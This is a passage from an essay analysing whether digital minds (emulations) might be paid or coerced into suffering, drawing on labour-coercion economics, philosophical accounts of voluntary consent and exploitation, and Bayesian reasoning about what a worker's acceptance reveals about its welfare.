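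Fenoaltea's historical cases mostly fit this pattern. In the silver mines of Potosí, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it were free. How much damage a careless worker could do also mattered. Fenoaltea estimates that an American slave in 1860 worked with about $200 of property that he could damage through carelessness or malice, an eighth of the price of a prime field hand. A Roman slave could tend vines that had cost about five times his own price to plant.

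Contract law looks much more like the vineyard, because one careless clause can cost a client more than running the digital lawyer for years. An employer could try to break legal work into small, easily checked pieces, as the plantations did with their work, and perhaps give each piece to a short-lived copy. But pain would be most useful for simple, easily checked tasks, and those are also the tasks that software without feelings is most likely to be able to do.

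Low wages also limit what an owner can gain. Fenoaltea notes that owning people is pointless where labour is so abundant that a worker produces no more than subsistence. A commenter on *The Future of Slavery* applied this to emulations, arguing that if they earned only 0.1% more than subsistence, even very cheap monitoring would use up the surplus. This is a good argument against expecting large profits from slavery, but it doesn't quite rule out threats. If threats raised output by 12% and supervision cost 2%, employers who used them could undercut the others. Prices would fall until the extra profit was gone, and employers who made no threats would go out of business.

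### What a worker without savings can pledge

A free worker can refuse a job that comes with threats, so it is less obvious why anyone would take one. Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, models an employer who uses pain to get a worker to do something. As Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) describe the model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, the worker has no wealth, so the employer can't fine her, but can punish her as well as reward her. She also has a fixed alternative to the job, and any contract she accepts must leave her at least that well off on average. Chwe finds that threatening pain can be rational, and that the workers threatened are those with bad alternatives. He uses this to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat children and not adults.

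In this example, the numbers are invented and all amounts are on top of the worker's running costs. Working hard is unpleasant, and she would want 10 in compensation for it. The job has a 90% chance of success if she works hard and a 50% chance if she slacks, and the employer can see whether it succeeded but not how hard she worked. Working hard raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, so she will do it only if success leaves her at least 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 better off than failure.

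An employer who uses only money has to pay the worker 25 for each success, or 22.5 per job on average, which leaves her 12.5 ahead after subtracting 10 for her effort. If her alternative is worth nothing, she would accept less. The employer can then pay her 12.5 for a success and, for a failure, inflict pain that she would give 12.5 to avoid. The gap between success and failure is still 25, so she still works hard, but her average pay falls to 11.25 and she is no better off than if she had refused the job. If her alternative were worth 12.5 or more, she would refuse any contract that included pain.

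One reason for the accepter's premium is that the worker who accepts the threat does the same work as the money-only worker but costs the employer 11.25 less per job. She also suffers in one job out of ten, even though she always works hard. If luck played a larger part, and hard work raised the chance of success only from 65% to 75%, the gap would have to be 100. The money-only worker would then cost 75 per job and the threatened worker 26.25, if the employer still thought hard work worth paying for. More luck therefore makes every incentive more expensive, and in this simple model it also raises the saving from using pain from 11.25 to 48.75 per job.

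A digital lawyer with no savings, who will lose her hardware if she refuses, looks a lot like Chwe's worker. If she had savings, she could put down a deposit and forfeit it when a job failed. The employer would prefer that to her pain, because he could keep the deposit but gains nothing from the pain. Even without savings, she might have her copy family put up the deposit or stake its reputation on her. The threat of being deleted if she is dismissed might also make her work hard. But that threat is weaker if the market has selected workers who don't mind deletion, and an employer might then find pain more useful.

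Pleasure is a better substitute. In Chwe's setting, rewards cost money and pain doesn't, but if Bostrom is right that mood will be easy to adjust, pleasure will cost about as little to produce as pain. The employer could promise the lawyer pleasure worth 25 to her after each success and nothing after a failure. She would work just as hard and come out 12.5 ahead, and the employer would pay only her running costs. Pain would have an advantage only if pleasure distracted her or couldn't make success enough better than failure. The second problem is most likely in jobs that depend heavily on luck, where a worker threatened with pain would often suffer despite doing everything right.

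Employers could also look for workers who don't need an incentive. A conscientious lawyer who can be trusted to work hard for a flat 10 is cheaper than the threatened lawyer at 11.25, and one who enjoys the work is cheaper still. Such people are hard to find, but that matters much less to an employer who can copy one of them a million times. Chwe's result is therefore less relevant to copies than to the factory children.

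It is doubtful that workers have ever agreed to such contracts. Economists often tell a story, which Steven Cheung repeated in 1983, that men who towed riverboats in China before communism agreed to hire monitors to whip anyone who slacked. *Did Chinese laborers on the Yangtze pay someone to whip them* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calls the story evidence-free. In *More Stephen Cheung, from my Manufacturing Discontent*, Michael Perelman also doubts Clark Nardinelli's claim that factories which beat children would have had to pay them more, and asks whether any parent believes that children make such calculations. The model's logic doesn't depend on these stories, but without them there is little evidence that real workers behave as it predicts.

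In Chwe's model, the employer can't affect the worker's alternative to the job, and coercion typically makes the arrangement more efficient. Acemoglu and Wolitzky let the employer spend money on making refusal worse, for example by hiring guards or confiscating documents. In their model, coercion still increases effort, but it always reduces total welfare because it is an expensive way to transfer value from the worker to the employer. It also discourages workers from learning skills that are useful only to their current employer, since a more productive worker is worth coercing more. An employer who controlled a digital worker's hardware or loans could worsen her alternative quite easily, so threats might spread even where they made the economy poorer.

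### Strain from working flat out

Bostrom's runner suffers because bodies hurt at full effort. A digital lawyer has no muscles or lungs to hurt, but she can still be bored, exhausted or afraid of making a mistake. An employer would keep these feelings only if removing them made her work worse. That could happen because nobody knew how to remove them without damaging her other abilities, or because the feelings themselves were useful. For example, worry may lead her to reread a clause that she would have let through if she were content.

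Evidence from human workers suggests that anxiety usually does more harm than good. *Agency and Anxiety* adds the inverted-U hypothesis, that performance improves with arousal up to a point and then declines, to a standard model of employers and workers. It also cites two reviews of research on neuroticism, a personality trait that includes anxiety. In one, neuroticism was the trait most closely related to motivation, and more neurotic people tended to be less motivated. In the other, it was second to conscientiousness as a predictor of job performance, and more neurotic people tended to perform worse. But these studies compare different people in ordinary jobs, so they don't show that a small, well-chosen amount of worry would make a particular lawyer worse at checking contracts.

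Exhaustion is easier to judge. A tired copy uses as much hardware as a fresh one, so an employer who can restart a worker from a rested state, as Shulman suggests, wastes machine time by running the tired one. Work that depends on a long memory is the exception. Suppose an exhausted lawyer who knows a case produces 80 units of work an hour, and a fresh copy would produce 100 an hour after spending 50 hours reading the files. The fresh copy is worth starting only if the case has more than 250 hours left. Otherwise, the employer does better to keep the tired lawyer working, unless a rest would restore her quickly.

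Hanson's objections to threats don't fully answer Bostrom's pessimistic case. Workers resent an employer who hurts them, and resentment leads to sabotage. But a worker whose maker gave her an anxious temperament may have nobody to resent, and may see her anxiety as taking the job seriously. If that anxiety made her even slightly more accurate, the risk of sabotage wouldn't stop employers from choosing it.

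### Customers who want suffering

Some customers would want the suffering itself, so the premium for workers who accept it doesn't depend on whether suffering motivates them to work harder. A scientist who tests a painkiller on emulations, or studies how trauma develops in them, needs subjects who are in pain. Cruel people might pay to hurt a mind that could really feel it, and one reader of Caplan's post imagined a religion that kept copies of sinners in endless torture.

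Some of the demand for workers who actually suffer would disappear if a convincing performance were enough. A film director could use a worker who only acts out suffering, but a researcher studying suffering would get false data from one. Jobs that require real suffering might be few, and competition among copies willing to do them would reduce the extra pay.

Accepters would then fall well short of taking over the workforce. If one job in a thousand required suffering, about one worker in a thousand would do such jobs, and accepters would have no advantage in the other 999. In the 82-round calculation, by contrast, accepters earn more in every job. In a workforce of a billion, about a million workers could still be doing jobs that require suffering.

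### Where the premise is plausible

Suffering is most likely to make digital workers more productive in research on suffering and other work where customers are buying the suffering itself. It could plausibly also help with simple, strenuous tasks that an overseer can check, if conscious minds do them, which may be rare. Near the end of a long project, keeping an exhausted worker could be more productive than switching to a replacement that would need too much time to catch up.

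Threats of pain would probably make workers less productive in most professional work, including contract law, and an employer who can copy conscientious people or reward workers with pleasure has little reason to use such threats. The most worrying jobs are those that require long, unimaginative attention and make mistakes expensive, such as checking other workers' output. A permanently anxious mind might do these jobs slightly better than a contented one. Nobody knows whether it would, but selection could favor anxious workers even if their advantage were very small, though it would take longer than with a large one.

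## Whether consent is voluntary when refusal means being shut down

A consent exception would cover the refuser from the earlier example only if her agreement counts as consent. She takes the painful job, which pays 112 a period, because her ordinary work pays 100, her hardware costs 105, and she has no savings or credit.

A digital worker who accepts a job that involves suffering because she would otherwise be shut down arguably doesn't consent voluntarily. The argument has three premises: a choice isn't voluntary if someone makes it because every alternative is unacceptable, the owner of her hardware will shut her down if she refuses, and being shut down is unacceptable. All three are open to dispute. The argument also doesn't apply to workers who welcome such jobs because the market selected them or their makers designed them to do so.

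### Choices with no acceptable alternative

The definition of voluntariness comes from the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, who laid the basis for it in *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) while criticising the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) explains it with two of Olsaretti's characters. Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She is free to leave because nobody would stop her, but she doesn't stay voluntarily, because she stays only to avoid dying on the way. Wendy isn't free to leave her city, which has an impenetrable fence around it, but she stays voluntarily because her reason for staying is that she is happy there.

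Whether a choice is voluntary depends on why the person makes it. The refuser is in Daisy's position. Another lawyer with the same bills who took the same painful job because she badly wanted to work on that case would be more like Wendy. We could tell them apart by giving each of them the missing 5.

Olsaretti judges whether alternatives are acceptable by an objective standard of well-being. Under a subjective standard, someone who thought champagne was the only acceptable drink could claim he had no real choice but to drink it. Colburn adds that an alternative is unacceptable only if it involves a loss that nobody could reasonably expect the person to bear, so missing a bonus would not make an alternative unacceptable.

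The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (1987) asked nearly the same question about human workers in *Are disadvantaged workers who take hazardous jobs forced to take hazardous jobs*, and concluded that they are forced. On Cohen's view, people can choose a job and still be forced to take it, because a person is forced when they have no acceptable alternative, even if they have unacceptable ones. A miner who picks the least dangerous of three dangerous pits has made a choice, but he still had to go down one of them.

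Nozick disagrees. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines 26 men and 26 women who all want to marry and who agree on how attractive each member of the other sex is. They pair off in order of attractiveness, until the last man and the last woman can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick thinks they still marry voluntarily, because the other fifty people had the right to marry as they did. He says the same about a worker who must work or starve. By that reasoning, the refuser takes the painful job voluntarily, provided that the hardware owner who charges her 105, the lawyers who undercut her and the lenders who turn her away are all acting within their rights.

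Cohen's counterexample is a justly convicted prisoner. The guards have a right to lock him in, but he doesn't stay in his cell voluntarily. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, makes a related complaint about Nozick's view of coercion. Both sides in the dispute over capitalist wages thought they were arguing about freedom. If coercion depends on who has which rights, they were arguing only about rights, and there would be no reason to ask about coercion once those were settled.

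This is especially awkward for digital workers, because nobody has settled their rights. If a worker has a right to keep running, her owner would violate it by shutting her down for refusing, so on Nozick's view her consent isn't voluntary. Without that right, her consent counts as voluntary. Lawmakers would therefore have to decide most of how the law should treat her before they could use her consent as a guide.

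A contributor to a Liberty Fund discussion (2015) uses "voluntary" even more broadly than Nozick does. The contributor says that a person who performs sexual services to avoid being beaten up acts voluntarily, given the alternatives, though the exchange is not "euvoluntary", a term for exchanges that are voluntary in a fuller sense. A consent exception using this broad definition of "voluntary" would cover a worker whose employer threatened to torture her for refusing.

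Anthony de Jasay makes a better objection to Olsaretti in Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*. He argues that she needs a yes-or-no answer, but acceptability comes in degrees. That is true, but laws often have to draw a line through something continuous, as they do with the age of majority. The lack of a clear cutoff does make her definition hard to apply to workers whose money is slowly running out.

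Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), imagines a woman on a small island who is constantly hunted by a fierce animal. All her choices are about staying alive, and Raz concludes that she lacks the range of options that an autonomous life requires. He says the same of a man stuck in a pit with plenty of food, who can decide only trivial things such as when to eat. A digital worker on a subsistence wage could resemble the hunted woman even if she could afford to turn down a particular job, so her voluntary consent to that job doesn't show that she has much control over her life.

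### Running slower instead of stopping

A digital worker who refuses may not have to shut down. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson doesn't expect falling incomes to push many emulations into slavery, because a poor emulation can run more slowly and stay free. Running at half speed would cut the refuser's bill from 105 to 52.5.

At half speed, she would also do half as much work. If s is her speed as a fraction of full speed, she earns 100s and pays 105s per period, so she loses money at any speed. Savings of 60 would last 12 periods at full speed and 120 at a tenth of it, but the 120 periods would feel like 12 to her. The extra calendar time would help if wages were about to recover, though by then her knowledge of contract law might be out of date.

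Slowing down does rescue a worker who has even a small income that doesn't depend on her speed. If an investment pays the refuser 1 a period, she could do ordinary work at one-fifth speed and break even, earning 20 from the work while running costs her 21. She could also stop working and run at 1/105 of full speed, experiencing about 14 minutes a day. Or she might find a job in which speed doesn't matter, such as advising a human client who takes a week to answer each question. Hanson's answer works for these workers, but not for one who lives entirely on competitive piece rates.

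An owner who needs the hardware could reduce the refuser's speed to zero, keep her file in storage, which would probably cost very little, and start her again later. If somebody had promised to restart her next month, the pause might be an acceptable alternative to pain. Without such a promise, she would have good reason to fear that it was permanent.

### What a copy loses when it ends

A copy that started this morning might share the attitude Hanson expects to spread, and think of being shut down this afternoon as forgetting a few hours. If so, shutdown may not be an unacceptable alternative for that copy.

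On Olsaretti's view, the copy's opinion doesn't settle the question, just as the champagne drinker's doesn't, but the facts may support that opinion. A copy that is four hours old has had little time to form friendships or plans that its original doesn't share. A copy that has run separately for ten years may have clients, friends and perhaps a spouse whom the original has never met. By an objective standard, ending the first copy could be acceptable and ending the second unacceptable, even if both had the same attitude to death. The premise is therefore much more secure for long-running copies than for ones that exist to do an afternoon's work.

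A copy who sees a shutdown as a lost morning has little reason to endure agony to prevent it. If she takes the painful job anyway, she presumably has some other motive and isn't the worker the argument was about. She could still be under pressure. In judging whether an alternative is acceptable, Colburn counts harm to people whose well-being the chooser treats as her own, so a copy who doesn't fear her own end might have no acceptable alternative if her wages also kept her sister running.

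Whether consent is voluntary also depends on what the worker believes about her alternatives. Colburn describes a bank manager, Hilda, who opens a safe because a robber is pointing a gun at her. She doesn't act voluntarily, even though the gun is empty, because she doesn't know she could safely refuse. Another manager, Grace, believes the robber's loaded gun is empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. She acts voluntarily, even though refusing would have killed her.

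An employer could put a digital worker in Hilda's position without making any threat. Suppose the firm stores everyone who refuses a painful job and restarts them the next day. If a worker wrongly believes the firm erases those who refuse, and accepts the job for that reason, her consent isn't voluntary, even though she had an acceptable alternative. So employers relying on a consent exception would at least have to tell workers exactly what happens if they refuse.

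### Why consent to surgery counts

Even if the argument succeeds and the worker doesn't take the job voluntarily, her consent might still be valid, meaning that it permits others to do something to her that would otherwise be wrong. A patient with a burst appendix agrees to an operation because she will die without it. By Olsaretti's definition she doesn't agree voluntarily, but the surgeon may operate if she agrees and may not if she refuses.

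Part of the explanation is that Olsaretti ties voluntariness to responsibility. Her reply to Colburn, also called *The Concept of Voluntariness*, treats voluntariness as a necessary condition for making people bear the consequences of their choices. The patient can give the surgeon permission without losing her claim to sick pay. Likewise, even if the refuser gave her employer permission, nobody can fairly tell her afterwards that the trauma is her own problem because she chose the job.

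The patient's case also differs from that of a worker facing shutdown in ways that might affect whether consent gives permission. The surgeon didn't cause the appendicitis. If he had poisoned her and then offered to operate in return for her savings, we would want him to operate, but he would have no right to the money.

Zimmerman builds his account of coercion around this difference. In his main example, a kidnapper leaves a worker on an island with two factories, both with terrible jobs. The kidnapper owns one and offers him work there as an alternative to starving. The owner of the other factory, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes the same offer. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the worker but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper prevented him from being somewhere better. An ordinary employer of the refuser is like the owner of the other factory, assuming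 the employer did nothing to raise her costs or cut off her other income.

Surgery is also meant to benefit the patient, while the digital worker's employer is trying to make money. Profit alone doesn't invalidate consent, since surgeons charge fees. The role of the pain matters more. An appendectomy hurts because the surgeon has to cut the patient open, and he uses an anaesthetic to prevent as much of the pain as he can. If he left out the anaesthetic to save money, his patient would probably still agree to the operation, because she would rather suffer than die, but her agreement would hardly excuse him.

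An employer could be in the same position. Suppose the firm could prevent the refuser's suffering at a cost of 3 without making her work worse. She would then earn 109 instead of 112, which is still enough to pay for her hardware. A firm that left the pain in would be saving 3 by letting her suffer. It would have a better excuse if the customer were studying pain and the job couldn't be done without it.

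The last difference is that an emergency surgeon has a duty to help. In *Exploitation's grounding problem*, Ferguson (2024) applies this to a rescuer who demands an extortionate sum from a drowning woman. If the rescuer had a duty to help her anyway, he is coercing her, because he is threatening to do something wrong unless she pays. The same reasoning would apply to an employer who had no right to leave a worker with her existing options because none of them was morally acceptable.

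An employer who met only one such worker might have a duty to cover the refuser's shortfall, which is only 5 a period. But if a million copies are in the same position, covering them all would cost 5 million a period, and firms that paid it would lose business to firms that didn't. The duty more plausibly falls on the state. If it does, a government that left workers without a minimum income, and then exempted employers because the workers had agreed to suffer, would be using its own failure to justify the exemption.

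So an ordinary employer could have the refuser's valid permission even though she doesn't give it voluntarily. This gives the consent exception only limited support, because the exception was meant to respect choices like that of the long-distance runner, who could have stayed at home. The refuser's consent, if it counts at all, counts for the same reason as the surgical patient's: the alternative is worse for her. The case for letting her suffer then depends on whether working in pain is better for her than stopping.

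### Deals that benefit both sides

Suppose working for a law firm is better for a digital worker than being shut down, and she prefers it. The firm has no duty to hire her, so it seems odd to criticise it for doing so more than its rivals, which did nothing for her. *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* (Richard, 2021) calls the principle behind this the nonworseness claim: if it is permissible not to deal with somebody at all, then a consensual deal that benefits both sides can't be wrongful exploitation. *Exploitation as a Path to Development* (Barnes, 2013) describes people defending sweatshops in this way, arguing that the workers choose the jobs and have no similar source of income.

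An example from the philosopher Joe Horton shows why the principle is doubtful. Two children are trapped in a collapsing building. A passer-by could go in and save one or both, but he would lose his arms either way. He may stay outside, but he may not go in and save only one child when he could save the other without further injury, even though saving one is better than saving neither. Similarly, a firm may be free not to hire the refuser, but that doesn't mean it may hire her and leave out the pain relief that costs 3.

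Alan Wertheimer, whose *Exploitation* (1996) shaped much of this debate, also rejected the nonworseness claim. He agreed that exploitation can leave both sides better off but argued that it can still be unfair. He considered a price fair if it matched what a competitive market would produce. In Richard's version of one of his examples, a motorist stuck in a snowstorm would pay up to 100 for a tow. A lone rescuer can charge the full 100. If a second rescuer arrives, competition brings the price down to 50, the least that either will accept. Wertheimer considered 50 the fair price, even though the motorist still has no choice but to pay someone.

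By Wertheimer's test, the refuser's employers would often do nothing unfair, because many firms compete for her work, so she gets the market price for it and they make little profit. Critics think the test is too lenient on markets. Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* reports that the philosopher Ruth Sample finds it conservative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) makes a similar point about an older economic definition that rules out exploitation under perfect competition. It argues that moral argument, not the definition of the word, should settle whether competitive markets exploit people.

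Cheap copying makes the problem worse. In the snowstorm, competition helps the motorist because two rescuers are competing for one customer. If there were two tow trucks and a hundred stranded motorists, the motorists would bid against each other until the competitive price reached 100. That price would pass Wertheimer's test, even though it seemed greedy when a lone rescuer demanded it. Workers who can be copied until wages reach subsistence are in the same position as the hundred motorists. The test also applies only to prices, and paying workers the market rate for agony doesn't reduce their suffering.

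Ferguson objects that valid consent removes the wrong of an unfair price. He could have sold his old smartwatch, worth $75, to a neighbour for $20 or given it to her. If we can give our property or labour away, he argues, we can also sell it for less than it is worth. This may be right about wages. But he does not extend the argument to deals that harm the person who consents, and says that doing so becomes more controversial as the harm gets greater. Applying it to severe suffering would therefore be much more controversial than applying it to an underpriced watch.

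Even if the firm does wrong, that may not be reason enough for the government to stop it. In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci (2019) defends what he calls the Reasonable View, that an employer can wrong workers by exploiting them even though others ought not to interfere, because the workers gain from the deal. This is perhaps the best argument for a consent exception, because if an inspector ends the painful job and does nothing else, the worker loses her income and her owner shuts her down.

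But a law closing all painful jobs might benefit the refusers who had agreed to do them, even if a law closing only one would not. Suppose hardware is scarce, and costs 105 only because workers who earn 112 from painful jobs have bid up the price. If the law closed one such job, the refuser who held it would stop running. If it closed all of them, nobody could pay more than 100 for long, and the price would have to fall to a level refusers could afford.

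### Four workers

One copy has savings of 60. Like the refuser, she is 5 short each period, so she can turn down painful work for 12 periods. Colburn says that a heavy drinker who stops because drinking will eventually kill him does so voluntarily, since one more drink probably wouldn't kill him. By the same reasoning, this copy accepts painful work voluntarily as long as she can afford one more refusal. But it is hard to believe that her consent becomes involuntary just because she has spent her last 5. A more sensible test is whether her savings give her a good chance of finding painless work that pays 105. If they do, she takes the painful job voluntarily. If there is no such work, her savings only let her postpone the same choice.

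There may be enough good jobs for some savers but not all. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with a key that will let only one of them out. Since nobody is trying to use it, each person is free to leave, but the ten are not free to leave together. *Are Workers Forced to Work?* (Ehring 2020) describes how Cohen used this kind of reasoning to support both sides of the dispute about whether capitalism forces workers to sell their labour. Each saver might therefore consent voluntarily even though the workforce as a whole could not move to good jobs.

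The refuser has no savings, and many firms are competing to hire her. Her consent isn't voluntary unless she can slow down and live on other income. But it probably still gives permission to a firm that didn't make her alternatives worse, pays the market rate and prevents whatever suffering it cheaply can. Such a firm is in roughly the surgeon's position. Her complaint is mainly against whoever could and should have given her a better alternative. A firm that had lobbied against a minimum income for digital workers would find it harder to deny contributing to her poverty.

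A copy whose employer owns the only hardware has a much stronger complaint. Suppose the machine costs the employer 60 a period to run, and he charges her 105. Her ordinary work earns her 100, so she could live comfortably at a competitive price near 60. She needs the painful job because of what he charges, and by Wertheimer's test he exploits her. John Locke thought a merchant could fairly charge the high market price for corn in a town close to famine, but could not fairly charge a ship in distress £5,000 for a £100 anchor.

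For Zimmerman, it also matters how the employer came to own all the hardware. He thinks someone who corners the market in penicillin coerces the patients who need it, but if an accident had destroyed every other supply, the owner of what was left would exploit them without coercing them. So an employer who bought up the other machines coerces the copy, while one whose rivals' machines burned down may not. But neither employer can rely on her consent. Each is the only person who can keep her running, and could do so for 100 a period while still making 40, which is a strong case for a duty to help. On Ferguson's view, threatening to neglect such a duty is enough for coercion.

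A final case is a copy who is in debt from the moment she starts. Her hardware costs only 80, leaving her 20, but she owes 25 a period for the cost of making and training her. Her original signed the loan agreement before she existed. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson says that debt doesn't seem strongly objectionable when it results from free choices, and also that most slavery today takes the form of debt bondage. The original may have chosen freely, but the copy had no opportunity to accept or refuse the debt.

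The lender chooses the size of the repayments, so they aren't a natural misfortune like appendicitis. That is true even if, as the lender could reply, the copy would not have existed without the loan, whatever that implies about her welfare. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who each bring a serious charge and then offer a plea bargain. One believes he can prove the charge. The other has a weak case and brings the charge to frighten the defendant into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor coerces the defendant. By that reasoning, a lender coerces the copy if it sets repayments at 25 so that she can't afford to turn down painful work, but not if it sets them at 25 to recover its costs on an ordinary schedule.

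She might also take the painful job because she thinks it wrong to default. Colburn would then call her choice voluntary, since he thinks a choice can be made involuntary only by serious harm to the chooser, not by a moral demand. Olsaretti disagrees. A lender could exploit Colburn's rule by making copies of people who are scrupulous about paying their debts.

Even the honest lender can usually recover its money another way. If it accepted 20 a period for longer, the copy could repay the loan from her ordinary work and refuse the painful job. If the lender could afford to wait but threatened to shut her down unless she paid 25, it would be making the painful job necessary, and her agreement to do it shouldn't count as consent.

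## What a worker's acceptance shows about its welfare

A worker's consent gives an employer permission, and it is also evidence about the worker's welfare. People usually know more about their own lives than a lawmaker does, and they tend to refuse deals that would make them worse off. If a lawyer turns down nine painful jobs and accepts a tenth, the tenth probably benefits the lawyer in some way.

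That inference depends on the lawyer's habit of turning down bad jobs. If employers mostly copy lawyers who don't turn down bad jobs, a "yes" will sound the same but be much weaker evidence that the job is good for the worker.

### Workers who nearly always say yes

Call a deal good if the worker is better off taking it than refusing it. This is a low bar, since a miserable job can be a good deal for someone whose only alternative is worse. As an illustration, suppose that half of all deals are good, and that workers accept 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an accepted deal is good:

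(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Suppose half of all offers are good for the worker, and workers accept 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 offers, they would accept 500, of which 50 would be bad for them. Acceptance therefore raises the probability that an offer is good from 50% to 90%. Now suppose selection has left workers who accept 99% of good offers and 95% of bad ones. They would accept 970 out of 1,000, of which 475 would be bad, so acceptance raises the probability only to about 51%.

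The numbers are invented, but the result depends mostly on how much more likely a worker is to accept a good deal than a bad one. That ratio is 9 for the first workers and 1.04 for the second.

This doesn't show that the second group is miserable. Perhaps selection has filled the workforce with people who love hard work, so 80% of the deals they are offered are good for them. A worker's acceptance then raises the probability that its deal is good from 80% to 81%. Or perhaps employers have stopped offering decent terms because workers will accept nearly anything, so only 20% of deals are good, and acceptance raises the probability to 21%. Acceptance changes the probability so little in both cases that any conclusion about the workers' welfare, good or bad, needs other evidence.

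Refusals are still informative. In the example with 1,000 offers, the second group refuses only 30, but 25 of those are bad deals. An inspector should therefore take a rare refusal seriously. But workers who refuse are the most likely to run out of money and stop running, so there may be few of them left to question.

Large numbers of acceptances also add little evidence that a job suits the workers if they are all recent copies of one worker who accepted it. We learn little more from a million such copies than from the first, whereas agreement among a million strangers with different tastes would be much stronger evidence.

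### Asking fresh copies until one agrees

An employer can make a worker's acceptance weaker evidence about its welfare without waiting for selection. Suppose a lawyer has a 5% chance of agreeing to a painful job each time she hears the offer. The employer starts a fresh copy of her from the same saved state, makes the offer, and tries another copy if she refuses. If the answers are independent, he has a better than even chance of at least one yes within 14 requests, and about a 99.4% chance within 100 (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). He can then show an inspector a genuine recording of the lawyer agreeing to the job.

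This is also an illustration, and it assumes that the copies' answers are independent, which favors the employer. Identical copies that hear the same words in the same conditions would presumably give the same answer, so he would have to vary something, such as the wording or the lawyer's mood when he saved the copy. Even then, their answers would probably be correlated, and he might need many more attempts.

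Suppose that on any one request the lawyer would accept a bad deal 5% of the time and a good deal 60% of the time. If half of deals are good, a yes to a single request raises the probability that the deal is good to about 92%. But if the employer was prepared to ask 100 times, an eventual yes leaves the probability at about 50%, because he would almost certainly have got one either way. Reporting only the yes would mislead readers in the same way as running an experiment 100 times and publishing only the run that worked.

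The missing information is how many copies refused. If the inspector learns that three copies refused before the fourth agreed, the probability falls to about 47%. If ten refused before one agreed, it falls to about 0.2%.

Employers also ask human applicants one after another until somebody agrees, and this is usually fine because people have different tastes. The applicant who accepts night work may really like being up at night. But if an employer asks a hundred fresh copies of one lawyer, the job would be about equally bad for all of them, since they have the same tastes. The copy who agrees may do so only because the employer phrased the question differently.

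### Armstrong and Hanson on lives that want to continue

Even if Hanson is right that selection would favour emulations who value a hard life, such a life might not be good for them. He and the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued about this on the web forum LessWrong, where Armstrong worried about a future full of emulations who would love life but be unhappy.

Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to think the typical animal, and the typical human in history, had a life not worth living. If so, Hanson said, Armstrong must see people like himself as a rare exception, and might doubt whether his own existence justified everything his ancestors had suffered to produce him. Armstrong said he would rather those lives had been better than more numerous. He would welcome a future without academics, without men or without any copy of himself, but not one full of death, with little individual choice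 and possibly a lot of pain.

Another participant asked Hanson to compare his scenario with life now. Hanson said it would add trillions of emulations "with lives worth living" to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and that this sounded good to him. But Armstrong doubted that the emulations' lives would be worth living.

In a related discussion on the forum, one commenter argued that an emulation's wish to live is some evidence, though imperfect, that its life is good, and that the evidence would be stronger if emulations also wanted more copies of themselves and faster hardware. Another asked what could possibly count as evidence of a bad life. Emulations that want to be copied are the ones that multiply, so a population of them would want more copies however miserable it was. Treating the desire for copies as evidence of welfare therefore raises the same Bayesian problem as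 treating acceptance of a job that way.

The critics are right about this, but their argument can be taken too far. Natural selection also made humans want to live, and most of us don't conclude that we can't tell whether our own lives are good. We have other evidence, such as remembering that we enjoyed last weekend. A human lawyer's agreement to an employment contract is still decent evidence about the lawyer's welfare, because evolution never selected people for agreeing to that particular contract. A digital worker's agreement would be weaker evidence if employers copied the workers who accepted, because they would be selecting for that answer.

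A translator in the exchange gave an example of how someone can want to live without thinking their life is good. The translator had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and did not want to die. But if someone had proposed creating another person to live the same life up to that point, the translator would have asked why on earth anyone would want to. So a worker who wants to keep running may still not think it was a good idea to start her.

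Hanson makes a better argument in the blog post *Jiro Lives Worth Living*, one that doesn't rely on anybody's wish to survive. He begins with Jiro Ono, an 85-year-old sushi chef who works all day, every day. Most people who saw a documentary about Jiro seemed to think his life worth living. Hanson then imagines him poor but warm, healthy and well fed, then making plywood instead of sushi, then only average because other workers have improved, though as absorbed in his work as ever. Finally, Hanson imagines a world filled with trillions of copies of the few hundred most dedicated workaholics, working for close to subsistence wages, and asks whether their lives would be worth living too.

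It is hard to find a step at which the life becomes bad, which is good evidence that low pay and long hours needn't make a digital worker's life bad. But every step keeps Jiro healthy and fascinated by his work. A worker in severe pain is a different case, even if she is willing to carry on. Even the original Jiro's case is a little ambiguous. The film critic Roger Ebert, whom Hanson quotes, wrote that Jiro is apparently not happy doing anything else, which could mean that he loves his work or that he can't stop.

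### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish wanting, the motivation to get something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The two usually occur together, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have separated them in animals. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food and will starve unless somebody feeds them. They still make the facial movements rats normally make to pleasant tastes when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths.

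Wanting can also occur without liking. In an experiment published in 2020, Shelley Warlow, Berridge and a colleague stimulated the central amygdala, a brain region involved in motivation, when rats encountered a rod that gave them painful shocks. The rats became attracted to the rod and repeatedly went back to shock themselves. Someone who judged the rod only by how eagerly the rats approached it would have concluded that it was good for them.

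An employer choosing which workers to copy sees only whether a worker takes the job and how well she does it. He therefore selects directly for wanting the job, and for liking it only so far as liking affects what she does. A developer who could edit workers' minds might increase wanting without regard to liking.

But unlike a rat with a stimulated amygdala, a lawyer deciding whether to sign a contract can think about what the work will be like and whether it is worth it. People with ordinary brains also learn to want many things by enjoying them, and faithful emulations of them would too, so a lawyer who keeps returning to a kind of work probably gets something out of it. The experiments show that strong motivation is possible without pleasure, but not how common this would be among digital workers.

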